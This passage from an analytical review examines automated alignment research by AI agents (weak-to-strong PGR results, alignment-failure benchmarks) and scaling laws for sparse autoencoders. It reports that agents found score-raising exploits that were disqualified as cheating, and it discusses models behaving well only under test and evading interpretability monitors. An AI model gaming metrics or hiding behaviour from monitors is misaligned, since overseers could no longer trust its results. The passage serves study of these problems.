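The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap in ability was substantial, the small model still did better than guessing, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. By EleutherAI's rough rule, the student had about 64 times its supervisor's pretraining compute, though the rule is only a guide here because the models come from different generations. The largest gaps in the 2023 experiments were far wider.

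The models had to predict which of two chat answers was better, a task much like the reward modelling on which OpenAI's methods had performed poorly. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents raised the PGR to 0.97 in five more days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

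Each agent had its own workspace, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. It could share findings and code with the other agents and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

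The comparison favored the agents over the people. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, and these two were adjusting known methods. The agents had seven times as long and could invent new methods. Nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved with 800 hours, but the agents cost $22 an hour, so the difference may not matter to a funder.

### A curve over research effort

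Wen and colleagues plotted PGR against cumulative hours of research, using the same supervisor and student models throughout. Their curve therefore shows how PGR changed as the methods improved, but not how it would change with a larger student. The 2023 curves showed results for models of different sizes using a fixed method.

That curve is in one way better for a funder, because money can buy research hours. But it is easy to read too much into it. Its main line shows the best PGR so far, which cannot fall, so even agents trying methods at random would produce a rising line. The line also has almost no room left to rise from 0.97, so another 800 hours could add little even if the agents made important discoveries.

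### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One, which reached 0.78, identifies which of the supervisor's labels are probably wrong and corrects them before training.

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better in several ways, for example with three wordings of the question and with the two answers in either order. Its average preference is a first guess at the truth.
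2. For each example, record how confident the supervisor was, how strong and how stable the student's preference was, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Estimate from these records how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example. This needs no correct labels, because the method looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the first guess with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule. The result is a corrected probability, called a posterior, that each answer is the better one.
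5. Train the student on these posterior labels, then re-estimate the supervisor's errors using the trained student's predictions and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on examples of this kind, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, and the label switches to A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability of A is about 31%, and the label stays B.

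The correction comes from the student's own predictions, so the method needs a student that already favors the correct answer strongly enough to outweigh a wrong label. The method that reached 0.93 also relies heavily on the student. Its last stage uses no labels and rewards the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. A high PGR therefore does not show that the weak supervisor steered the student. On a question where the student confidently favored the wrong answer, methods like these could make it worse.

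### Transfer to new data and to a production model

The 0.97 comes from chat examples that the researchers had kept out of training. Some were from the same datasets as the training examples and others from two different collections, so the student had learned more than the peculiarities of its training data. But the agents received scores on these test examples throughout their research.

The researchers had reserved mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct, as a harder test for methods found on the chat data. They tested two methods, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's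 answers before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues then tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out examples, which was within the noise. The posterior-label method had scored 0.78 on the chat data, and they report no production test of the method that scored 0.97. Other accounts do not clearly distinguish the two methods. Anthropic's summary refers to the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had shown no significant effect in production.

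The researchers traced the failure to the method's first step. Before training, Sonnet 4's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student gives A a 50% chance instead of 80%, B stays ahead with 60% and the label doesn't change. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit what the model knew. They asked it to choose A or B with a single token and didn't try letting it reason first.

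That explanation is plausible, and one failed trial of one method is weak evidence against the whole approach. But weak-to-strong methods are supposed to elicit the knowledge already in a strong model. If this method works only after someone has found the right way to prompt the model, developers need a way to tell, without correct labels, whether they have found it.

### Why unlimited scoring changes what the number means

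A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a method's accuracy only if nobody uses it to choose the method. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide what to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to compare candidate methods during development.

Suppose agents try 100 methods, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 test questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and if the errors are independent, the luckiest method will score about 73.6%. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, that method's measured PGR will be 0.68, although its true PGR is 0.5. The effect is smaller for real methods because they share many of their errors, but it can grow when agents build their next method on the luckiest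 one.

Luck on the chat examples can't explain the 0.94 on mathematics, so the best method had clearly captured something real. But the agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the behaviour only at very strict limits, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. On mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data did well even on test questions that were harder or came from a different source. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

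### Automatable research or a weak metric?

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical where a computer can grade the outcome, and that the bottleneck is moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. On this view PGR served its purpose, because $18,000 of computing was enough to make measurable progress. Anthropic hopes that such methods, if they generalized well enough, could help train agents to judge research with no clear measure of success. It also warns that this problem was unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

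It is unclear how far the result extends to research in general. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and they responded to critical reviews by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the agents had no external score, like PGR in the April work, to show them when they were on the right track.

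If evaluation is now the bottleneck, agents that could build evaluations would help. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to create a difficult benchmark for AI research. Without human direction, it produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When a person supplied detailed instructions and selected the source material, the scores on two other benchmarks fell to 84 and 66. The undirected result comes from a single run with ten tasks, and a hard benchmark is not necessarily a good one. Still, the result suggests that agents are currently better at improving a metric than at designing one.

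Sceptics think a number this easy to raise is weak evidence of anything else. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, cites the April study as an example of agents optimizing a metric that people made. People still have to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgment is especially difficult in alignment research, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether a proxy was right. Optimizing research for human approval makes the judgment harder still, since the surviving mistakes tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow once agents invent their own metrics, because any flaw in a metric will carry over into all the research that optimizes it.

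The April study is good evidence that effort raises PGR, and the result on mathematics shows that some of the improvement carries over to a new task. It is much weaker evidence that the improvement makes models safer. The gain halved on code and was indistinguishable from zero in the one production trial, and nobody measured whether the trained models behaved any better. The PGR of 0.97 also shouldn't be read as progress from the roughly 0.1 that OpenAI reported for reward modelling, because the models and data are different and the agents selected their methods by PGR.

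### Targeting alignment failures directly

Researchers who doubt that PGR tracks safety value can give the agents a different target. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten failures, including deception, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests. Wen and Kirchner had worked on the April study.

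Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tried to raise the following score on several public safety benchmarks at once:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

This measure has the same form as performance gap recovered (PGR), but it has no supervisor and no strong ceiling. If a model avoids deception in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, it has closed half the gap to 100%. For each failure, the agents optimized the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The agents never saw the test examples. A monitoring model checked their code, and the evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

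For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri results improved as the benchmark scores rose. This is better evidence that the metric measures something real than the April study had for PGR. The improvement did not generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark, and the agents in the April study had optimized one PGR score on one task.

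Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating and excluded them.

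In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method brought the model to 65% on Petri, close to the released version's 72%. Petri was an independent check for the smaller models, but not in this trial, where it was the target.

Chen and colleagues note that their benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's term "well-characterized" is more accurate, because agents can work on a failure in this way only after people have recognized it and built a way to measure it. The benchmarks are closer than PGR to the harms that a developer wants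 to prevent today, but the August experiments have no weak supervisor, so they do not test whether people could correct a model whose answers they cannot judge.

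## Sparse autoencoder scaling laws

PGR and the August benchmarks both score a model's answers, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could do well on them. This is one reason some researchers would rather examine a model's activations to find out what it represents. Single activations are hard to interpret because each seems to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit, or latent, corresponds to one concept, such as deception or a particular city. Anthropic in May 2024 and OpenAI in June 2024 published scaling laws for how an SAE's error changes as its dictionary grows.

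### How a sparse autoencoder works

We can treat the activations at one layer of a language model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space. They also think that models use superposition, which means representing far more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. This is plausible because any one passage of text involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent.

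An SAE tries to recover those directions in three steps.

1. The encoder compares the activation with n learned directions, one for each latent, and gives each latent a score.
2. A selection step called TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by a direction that belongs to that latent, and adds up the results.

In symbols, with x for the activation and b for a learned offset:

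z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b))

reconstruction = W_dec·z + b

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. Researchers don't specify which concepts the network should learn. OpenAI divides the squared distance by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess.

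Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the activations averaged zero, and one activation was (2, 1). With a dictionary of two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one active latent, the first direction has the higher score, 2 against 1, so the reconstruction is (2, 0). The squared error is 1, which is 20% of the activation's squared length of 5. If the dictionary also has a third direction, (0.8, 0.6), that direction has the highest score, 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The reconstruction becomes (1.76, 1.32), and the error drops to about 3%, whether or not the new direction matches a concept a person would recognise.

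The training loss for Anthropic's SAEs included a penalty on latent activity. The penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks those that should be active. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active latents, k, directly.

Both companies expected to need very large dictionaries because large models contain so much information. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. If each borough and street has its own direction, a dictionary with a few thousand latents cannot cover them all.

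### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic showed that SAEs could find interpretable latents in a tiny one-layer language model. The main worry was that the method would not scale to models people use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) tested it on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, using SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, which Anthropic calls features.

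The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, a larger dictionary gets fewer steps. To find the best balance, the team trained many SAEs with different combinations of latents and steps. As compute increased, the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing slightly faster. The team used this analysis to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent dictionary, and extrapolated another trend to choose the learning rates for its larger runs.

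As predicted, the larger runs reached lower losses. But the loss in Anthropic's curve, which is the reconstruction error plus the penalty on activity, is only a proxy for what researchers want. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this loss was the best quantity to minimise. A different penalty they tried improved their proxy metrics but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they did not understand.

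Counting latents also overstates how much a dictionary grew. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its 12 million live latents were only about 11 times as many. Some of these were finer versions of latents in the smaller dictionaries. For example, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

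### How rare a concept can a dictionary hold?

Templeton and colleagues also measured coverage, which is closer to what a safety team needs. They took between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had a latent of their own. The result depended closely on how often the concept's name appeared in text like the training data. A concept had even odds of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents for the same odds.

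This is a more useful scaling relationship than the loss curve, because researchers can use it to predict what kind of concept a larger dictionary would add. It also suggests that larger dictionaries would need much more compute. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times data, so it would grow with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times the compute, assuming the share of dead latents stayed the same.

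How much this matters for safety depends on the concept. Deception and secrecy are common subjects in human writing, and Anthropic found latents related to both. A new method of attack, or a plan that only an AI system would have reason to form, might barely appear in the training data. The model could still represent a rare concept through several common ones, just as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. The reconstruction would then contain the information, but a monitor that relies on a single latent would miss it.

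Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model did. The researchers called this untenable and said the field had to find much more efficient algorithms.

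### OpenAI's 16 million latents

OpenAI's paper followed in June 2024, and the conference version, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, appeared in 2025. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, including GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they used a layer five-sixths of the way through each model. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

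Dead latents were the main obstacle here too. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of OpenAI's experiments. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, by starting each latent with the same direction in the encoder and decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary. At a fixed number of active latents, the error also fell faster with dictionary size under TopK than under the older design. So some of the improvement at large scale came from better methods, which a curve for a fixed method does not capture.

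For the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, they fitted this law:

error = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The law predicts that error falls from 0.41 to 0.24 as C increases from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, the range marked on the plot's horizontal axis. The smallest SAEs did not fit the trend.

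With this exponent, error falls slowly as compute grows. Halving the reducible part of the error takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. An SAE that starts at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would reach the first halving at about 4% of GPT-4's compute, with an error of 0.16. The second halving would take almost 150 times the compute that went into GPT-4, and the SAE would still explain only one layer. Fits of language-model loss that include an irreducible term typically have an exponent of about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times as much compute.

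### Adding latents or activating more of them

Gao and colleagues fitted a second law to SAEs that they had trained until the error stopped improving. It gives the error as a function of the number of latents n and the number of active latents k, using natural logarithms:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·log k − 0.017·log n − 0.042·log k·log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·log k)

The second exponential is the irreducible loss, since it doesn't depend on n. To see how the law works, set k to 32, whose logarithm is 3.47. The terms in n combine to −(0.017 + 0.042 × 3.47)·log n, or −0.163·log n, so the law becomes

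error = 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.199

With a million latents, the first term is 0.158 and the predicted error is 0.357. With 16 million, they are 0.101 and 0.300, so using 16 times as many latents reduces the predicted error by about a sixth. The table extends the calculation to larger dictionaries and to k = 128.

| Latents | Predicted error, 32 active | Predicted error, 128 active |
| --- | --- | --- |
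| 1 million | 0.357 | 0.278 |
| 16 million | 0.300 | 0.232 |
| 1 billion | 0.250 | 0.199 |
| 1 trillion | 0.216 | 0.182 |
| No limit | 0.199 | 0.177 |

The plot of this law stops short of a million latents, so every row is an extrapolation, and the last three extrapolate much further. Those three are still worth calculating because OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents. According to the law, two-thirds of the error at 16 million latents with 32 active would remain however large the dictionary.

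Reducing the error by letting more latents be active takes much less compute than adding latents to the dictionary. A dictionary of 1 million latents with 128 active has a lower predicted error than one of 16 million with 32 active. But a person or an automated monitor then has four times as many latents to make sense of for every token. A researcher who wanted only a low error would keep raising k and end up with something about as hard to read as the original activations.

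The two laws also give different irreducible losses. With unlimited compute, both should approach the same error if k is the same. The compute law puts this error at 0.09, while the joint law puts it between 0.16 and 0.20 for the values of k that Gao and colleagues plotted, 32 to 512. Lourie and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where estimates of irreducible loss varied widely between samples of runs. Gao and colleagues found that including an irreducible loss term substantially improved both fits, and they suggested that the activations may contain unstructured noise that no dictionary of directions can capture efficiently. The flattening of the curve is therefore much better supported than any estimate of its final level.

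### Lower error without better latents

Gao and colleagues called the compute law "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because reconstruction error is not a fair way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Unlike a language model's predictions, an SAE's reconstructions are of little use in themselves, since anyone who has them also has the original activations. Researchers train SAEs to get the latents, and having more latents makes a low error easier to achieve. With 32 latents active at a time, increasing the total from 1 million to 16 million multiplies the number of possible selections by about 16^32, which allows up to 128 more bits of description for each activation. Some of the fall in error may come from this extra capacity rather than from latents that match the model's concepts more closely.

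The objective becomes useless when taken to its limit. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with k = 1, the maximum sparsity, and we would learn nothing from it about how the model works. Nobody is close to training such a dictionary, but the example shows that lower error at the same sparsity isn't always an improvement. In terms of the sweet lesson, more compute makes an SAE better at its objective, but reaching that objective doesn't guarantee an interpretable model.

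A third caution is that SAEs scale worse on larger language models. With the number of active latents fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more total latents to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, meaning that doubling the number of latents reduced the error by less than it did on a smaller model. An SAE team that kept the same budget while its company trained larger models would therefore fall behind, and even a budget that allowed for more latents each time might not be enough. The main scaling curves do not show this because they hold the language model fixed.

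### 98.2% fidelity or 10% of GPT-4's compute

A direct test of what a reconstruction leaves out is to put it in place of the real activations, let the language model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers had often reported the result as the share of the loss recovered:

fidelity = (loss with activations set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

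By this measure, the 16-million dictionary scored 98.2%. But its reconstructions lowered the quality of GPT-4's predictions to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

These results describe the same dictionary, and they are compatible because setting the activations to zero raises the model's loss so much. OpenAI gave only the two summary figures, so the losses in this example are invented. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when the activations are zero, and is 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase, so its fidelity is 98.2%. But 2.18 is 9% higher than 2.0, and with the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models, cutting the training compute by a factor of between five and six would also raise the loss by 9%. Gao and colleagues pointed out that even a very poor reconstruction would score well against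 a baseline this weak, and they considered the compute equivalent the more natural measure.

A drop to the performance expected from a tenth of GPT-4's compute is a large loss for anyone trying to explain the whole model. It may matter less to someone who wants to detect one kind of behaviour, if the reconstruction preserves the relevant information. Neither figure measures whether it does. The missing performance could come from many small inaccuracies or from the complete absence of some rarer skills.

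### Did the latents get better with size?

Besides measuring reconstruction error, Gao and colleagues tested the latents in four other ways and found that larger dictionaries generally did better on all four.

- **Effect on the language model's loss.** At a fixed k, the damage done by substituting the reconstruction followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error.
- **Recovery of known concepts.** For 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, the team looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries of GPT-2 small tended to contain a better one.
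- **Simple explanations.** An automated method tried to describe when each latent is active, using short patterns of words with gaps. These patterns were most accurate for dictionaries with many latents and few active ones.
- **Narrow effects.** The team switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. The changes were more concentrated for larger dictionaries.

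The argument for investment needs evidence like this, which compares the plotted metric with measures closer to the dictionaries' purpose. The improvements rule out the most pessimistic view, that larger dictionaries score better on the plotted metric only because they have more room. But most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model far weaker than GPT-4, and the effect of raising k depended on the measure. A higher k made the latents harder to explain with word patterns, but it improved the recovery of known concepts and narrowed the effects of switching a latent off. Both gains reversed at k = 512, where the number of active latents was two-thirds of the number of dimensions in the layer.

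Progress on explanations was also modest in absolute terms. The team ran GPT-2 small after replacing every latent's activity with the value its word pattern predicted. At best, the model did better than one that guesses each token from the previous token, which is a low standard. Many latents in GPT-4 still responded to several unrelated things. A pattern can also look convincing on the examples where a latent is active but be far too broad. In one earlier case, the explanation "stop" scored well for a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", because the score hardly counted false alarms. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as latents become more specific, so a larger dictionary is in one respect harder to check.

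### A different law at each layer

OpenAI fitted its joint law at a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same form of law separately to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 844 SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. With 50 latents active, OpenAI's law gives an exponent of 0.181 for dictionary size. Five-sixths of the way through the models, the depth OpenAI had used, the Gemma exponents were within about 0.03 of this value. They were close to their peak there, and were lower in the middle layers and at the end.

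If the benefit of extra latents varies across GPT-4's layers as it does in the Gemma models, OpenAI happened to measure its scaling law at a layer where they help unusually much. Anthropic chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because abstract concepts seemed most likely to appear there, and extra latents help less around the middle of the Gemma models. A budget for interpreting a whole model should therefore not assume that OpenAI's exponent holds at every layer.

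Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations. If activations lie on a curved surface, an SAE has to approximate it with flat pieces, each made from combinations of a few straight directions. Smaller pieces fit better, but a curved surface with many dimensions takes an enormous number of them. In the 9-billion-parameter model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Measures of shape also predicted the exponents of whole blocks of layers left out of the fit, which formulas based on depth alone failed to do.

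In real models, curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together, so the team trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where it could vary each separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

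These results may explain some of OpenAI's irreducible loss. That explanation is less encouraging than noise, because the curved structure that an SAE misses could be part of how the model represents a concept. But the evidence for a limit is thin. Only six Gemma layers had SAEs of enough comparable sizes to estimate an irreducible loss, and most had just two. The larger dictionaries also had different training budgets from the smaller ones. Zaher and colleagues claim only that extra latents reduce the remaining error slowly over the range they could study, and they leave open whether it would vanish with unlimited latents.

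### Guide Labs' claim for a different kind of model

Researchers use SAEs to interpret models that have already been trained. Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable from the start, published scaling laws for its approach in August 2026. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* describes models trained on data labelled for more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, each model has to divide its internal state into labelled concepts, concepts learned without labels, and a remainder.

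Guide Labs measured how accurately its models detect the labelled concepts, how separate they keep the labelled and discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well each learned concept matches its human description. All four measures improved with compute across a thousandfold range. Larger models were better at detecting labelled concepts and keeping them separate from discovered ones, while more training data improved the match with human descriptions. The company also used its smaller models to forecast the results of an 8-billion-parameter model. Three of the four forecasts were close, and the model separated the two kinds of concepts better than predicted.

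These forecasts support the trend better than anything in the SAE papers on the quality of latents. But this is a company's claim about its own architecture, and training directly targets at least two of the measured properties, detecting the labelled concepts and keeping the two kinds of concept separate, so we would expect those to improve with scale. The fits were also looser than is usual for scaling laws. Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation, and treating model size and data separately raised this to 62% to 94%. Guide Labs describes the four properties as necessary for the interface it built. High scores on all four would not show that a monitor could catch a model hiding something, especially if the relevant concept was not among the 33,000.

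The result weakens the pessimistic assumption that models inevitably become harder to interpret as they grow. It is not direct evidence about whether a larger SAE would help with models like GPT-4 or Claude, which nobody trained in this way.

### What the companies said and what they invested

Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team since the 2023 result. Anthropic therefore committed to scaling SAEs before it had the scaling laws, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team existed before its PGR curves. The laws helped Anthropic decide how to divide a compute budget it had already chosen to spend. They can help with this even if the loss is only a rough proxy, because a team with a fixed budget still has to pick a dictionary size and a training length.

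Anthropic described the remaining difficulty as largely an engineering problem. In a post for engineers, it predicted that engineering would be a major bottleneck for interpretability and ultimately for AI safety, and it invited readers to apply for jobs. Elsewhere it compared moving from its first tiny model to a production model to going from a bottle rocket to a Saturn V. It publicly described investing in staff and large training runs, but gave no budget that would allow a comparison with other safety work.

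Anthropic's best argument that the result mattered for safety came from experiments on individual latents. When the team set a latent for scam emails to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. In another test, the model was asked to forget a word and falsely replied that it had. When the team strengthened a latent for internal conflict, the model replied that it had not forgotten the word. These experiments show that some latents influence behaviour in the expected direction. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a latent for deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They write in the abstract of the paper's 2026 edition that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

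OpenAI came closer to using the curve itself as a selling point. In its announcement, it advertised "smooth and predictable scaling, with better returns to scale than prior techniques", and it released the code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small so that others could continue the work. It hoped the latents would help monitor and steer models in the short term, and planned to test this on its frontier models. In the longer term, it hoped interpretability could give strong assurances about a model's behaviour. In the same announcement, it admitted that many latents were still hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check an interpretation. Two of the paper's best-known contributors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the previous month, as Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*.

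Critics objected more to the lack of comparison with other tools than to the scaling laws. *EIS XIII*, a forum post about Anthropic's paper, argued that the work relied on illustrative examples and did not yet show that SAEs were "helpful and competitive" for finding and fixing problems in models. Templeton and colleagues had made a small comparison with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. They built each probe from the same few examples they had used to find a latent, and most of the probes could not steer the model as the latents could. They attributed this to the small number of examples and said it remained to be seen whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

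## Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

A linear probe is the natural alternative to an SAE latent for detecting a known concept. It needs labelled examples, but it takes little compute to train, and it works on the original activations, so reconstruction error doesn't affect it. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with probes and other simple tools on a larger scale than Anthropic had, and most of the results were unfavourable to SAEs.

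### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

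They built each SAE probe in four steps.

1. Run the language model on every text and record the activation at the last token.
2. Pass the activation through the SAE's encoder to see which latents are active.
3. Find the k latents whose average activity differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples, with k set to 16 or 128.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those latents alone.

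An SAE discards some information, so Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect it to help when good data were plentiful, but they thought it might when data were poor. If the latents match real concepts, a classifier that chooses among a few of them has fewer ways to go wrong than one that searches thousands of dimensions for the right direction.

The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the original activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers asked how much a practitioner who already had these five would gain from adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. The score was the area under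 the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Adding a method to this procedure can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 in validation and 0.91 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and loses 0.01 on the test. Something like this happened under normal conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, where the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and the average test score fell slightly.

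The difficult conditions were the real test.

| Condition | Range tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 19 proportions of "yes" examples, from 5% to 95% | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | 11 levels, with up to half the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
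| Shifted data | 8 tasks with 300 altered test examples each | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation scores no longer predict test scores when labels are noisy or the data has shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

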